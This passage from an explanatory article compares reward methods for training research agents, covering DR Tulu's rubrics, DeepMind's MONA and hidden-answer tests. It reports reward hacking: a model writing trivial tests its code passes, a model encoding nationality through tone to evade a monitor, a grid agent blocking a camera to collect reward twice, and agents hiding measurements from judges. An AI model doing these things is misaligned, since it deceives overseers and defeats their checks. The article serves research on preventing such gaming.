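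The judge model rates each criterion 0, 0.5 or 1. Criteria that describe faults have negative weights.

For most training questions, the trainer first searches the web and has GPT-4.1 write criteria based on the question and the documents found. These criteria stay in use throughout training. GPT-4.1 also reads each group of attempts during training, including their searches, and writes new criteria. Some reward useful information newly found in an attempt, and others penalize bad behavior, such as copying retrieved text word for word to make citations look accurate.

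The trainer then removes any added criterion that gives every attempt the same score and keeps those whose scores vary most, because GRPO learns only from differences between attempts' scores. But the criteria that separate attempts best aren't necessarily the most important. For example, if no attempt includes a control group, the trainer removes a criterion that requires one, even though the missing control may be every attempt's main flaw.

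Shao and colleagues compared fixed rubrics in short training runs of 500 steps, all starting from the same 8-billion-parameter model trained by imitation. The scores are averages over the four sets of report questions.

| Criteria | Average score |
|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 54.7 |
| One general prompt for all questions | 54.8 |
| Written for each question without searching | 55.6 |
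| Written for each question after a search | 56.7 |

The full training raised the final model's score from 53.9 to 65.6, close to the 64.9 of OpenAI's deep research agent. Most of that gain didn't depend on changing the criteria, which added at most 2 points in longer runs. The method also doesn't need a judge much stronger than the model being trained. After 1,000 steps, a model trained from Qwen3-8B scored 58.3 when Qwen3-8B also served as rubric writer and judge, and 59.6 when GPT-4.1 and a smaller version of it filled those roles.

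People wrote or checked the criteria used in these tests, so the gains don't come only from satisfying the training rubrics. But higher reward during training didn't always mean higher test scores, so changing the criteria evidently doesn't keep reward and test scores fully aligned. DR Tulu also rates the finished report and gives the whole attempt one main score. It rewards some signs of good method, such as accurate citations, but doesn't single out the step responsible for credit.

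### MONA: approving steps before seeing their results

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) addresses a different problem, in which an agent uses an early step to make a later score easier to earn. For instance, a research agent might choose inclusion rules that leave out awkward studies so that its final summary looks clear and well supported. Each step could look acceptable by itself.

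In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns to choose the action that maximizes

reward for this step + expected rewards for later steps

MONA replaces the second term:

reward for this step + overseer's approval of this step

The overseer, a person or a model, estimates how much the step will help with the rest of the task. The approval must not depend on what happens next. The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways the overseer expects to be useful. Farquhar and colleagues prove that training then gives the agent no incentive to influence later states or rewards. The agent still has an incentive to influence its current approval, for example by making a bad plan sound convincing.

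The Google DeepMind team tested this in three settings. In the first, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem, then code that had to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were correct, but not on whether they covered the whole problem. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as ones that all had the same answer, and then code that passed them without solving the problem. With MONA and the same rewards, the model scored lower on its own tests but higher on a separate set of good ones.

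The second setting involved invented loan applications. Gemini first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then approved or rejected it based on the rewritten text. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. By design, nationality predicted the right decision every time, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. The model trained the ordinary way learned to convey nationality through its tone, describing the same finances favorably for a Welsh applicant and more critically for an English one. The monitor missed this, but the model's accuracy dropped sharply when the researchers changed only the nationality. The MONA model got roughly the best score possible without using nationality, and changing it made no difference.

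In the third setting, a simple agent on a grid had to push one box into a hole, and a camera would then end the task. Agents that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera with one box and then collected the reward twice. The MONA agent pushed in one box, as intended. When the researchers made the approval less accurate, the agent needed to plan further ahead to succeed.

### What approval costs, and where it fails

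MONA's benefit depends on giving approval without using outcomes. Farquhar and colleagues tried approving each rewritten loan application based on how well a frozen model's decision turned out. The agent then learned to sway the frozen model through the tone of its summary, and the applicant's nationality affected decisions again. Step values estimated from continuations have the same weakness because they also depend on outcomes.

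The drawback of MONA is that an agent can't learn good strategies that its overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. MONA would probably never have taught AlphaGo that move. A search agent could likewise fail to learn an odd but effective query.

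The overseer's approval also depends on how they expect the agent to behave. In the earlier choice between a technical archive and an encyclopedia, an overseer who expects the agent to skim will approve of the encyclopedia, even if the agent would read thoroughly and do better with the archive.

MONA also can't prevent an agent from gaming a single step. In the programming experiment, the code could check for the expected tests and print the expected answers. The language-model experiments had only two steps each, so it is unknown how well MONA would work for an agent that makes dozens of searches. In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA for the systems of the time, arguing that monitoring could still catch most reward hacking. They intended it for much more capable systems.

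Commercial pressure may also work against it. Stuhlmüller and Byun expect developers to feel strong pressure to optimize every part of a system for an overall measure wherever one exists. MONA agents score lower on the measured reward almost by definition, so a developer who compared agents only on that reward would reject MONA even when it gave better results.

### A well-controlled test that finds nothing

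In an invented example of how these rewards differ, three agents test whether an additive makes plants grow at least 5% taller, the smallest gain worth paying for. The additive has no effect, but nobody knows this.

- The careful agent randomly assigns 200 plants to the additive and 200 to a comparison group, and names height as its main measurement in advance. It finds a difference of 0.5%, with a 95% margin of error from −2% to 3%, and reports no worthwhile effect.
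- The hasty agent does the same with five plants in each group and also reports no effect.
- The selective agent uses 200 plants in each group but measures 20 traits without naming a main one. It reports only the trait that improved, as if it had planned to measure that one all along.

If the traits are independent and the additive does nothing, the selective agent has a 64% chance of finding at least one trait that passes the usual 5% significance test.

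The careful agent's null result is much stronger evidence against a gain than the hasty agent's. If plants vary as much as the careful agent's margin of error implies, its test would detect a true 5% gain about 98% of the time, while the hasty agent's test would detect one only about 10% of the time. A reader who initially thought a 5% gain and no effect were equally likely should lower the probability of a gain from 50% to about 2% after the careful agent's null result, but only to about 49% after the hasty agent's.

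The rubric in the table below gives one point each for having a comparison group, using enough plants and naming the main measurement in advance. It subtracts one point for hiding measurements and divides the total by three. The last column assumes an overseer who reads the plan before the test and notices its flaws.

| Agent | Reward for a positive finding | Reward for the true answer | Rubric, report only | Rubric, full record | Approval of the plan |
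|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Hasty | 0 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Selective | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.33 | 0 |

A trainer can't reward agents for reaching the true answer here, because the truth is unknown. Even if it were known, this reward would treat the careful and hasty agents the same. A judge that scores interesting findings higher would be worse, because it would reward only the selective agent.

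The rubric works well only if the judge sees the full record of the experiment. A judge that reads just the report gives the selective agent full marks, and training would then encourage agents to hide their other measurements. With the full record, GRPO would give the careful agent an advantage of +1.22, the hasty agent zero and the selective agent −1.22. The hasty agent still scores too high because the rubric counts each criterion separately, so the agent gets credit for a comparison group that is nearly useless with so few plants. Awarding the other points only when there are enough plants would correct this.

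Approval also doesn't penalize null results, because the overseer scores the plan before anyone knows what the test will find. If the plan also got credit for how impressive the later report looked, as in ordinary reinforcement learning, measuring 20 traits would become a good strategy. Approving the plan doesn't guarantee an honest report, though, so the trainer still has to check the report against the record.

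### Testing method scores with hidden answers

Trainers can test a method score on questions whose answers are known but hidden from both the agent and the judge. They would train one copy of an agent on the method score alone and another on an outcome reward, then compare both with the untrained agent on new questions. If the method score kept rising while accuracy stalled or fell, the agent would be learning to satisfy the judge without doing better research. Cheng and colleagues detected the gaming in PURE this way.

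DR Tulu provides a small test of this kind. Its reinforcement learning used only report questions and rubrics, but Shao and colleagues also tested it on short questions with known answers. Average accuracy rose from 58.0% after imitation training to 61.3% after reinforcement learning. Most of the gain came from one benchmark, WebWalkerQA, which rose from 31.9% to 39.0%. The gains of 0.4 and 2.4 points on the other two could be due to chance. Rewarding better reports apparently didn't make the agent less accurate, but the tested version seems to come from early in training, and gaming of the rubrics can appear later.

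Hiding an answer is difficult if the agent remembers it or can find it online. One solution is to use questions that were answered only after the agent's information was collected. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave six language models the scientific literature as it stood in 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their research proposals with what the same fields published in 2026. The models matched researchers on broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches. This comparison has a serious drawback as a test of method, because a proposal can be sound even if nobody has pursued it, and a popular approach can be wrong. Rewarding these matches would therefore encourage agents to conform to what other researchers do.

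Testing agents on questions with definite, hidden answers avoids that problem, but existing methods could settle most of these questions. An agent might do well on them and still fail on harder ones. A tougher test would include questions where the evidence available at the time pointed to the wrong answer. An agent with sound method would often get these wrong, so the trainer should also check whether it reported how weak the evidence was.
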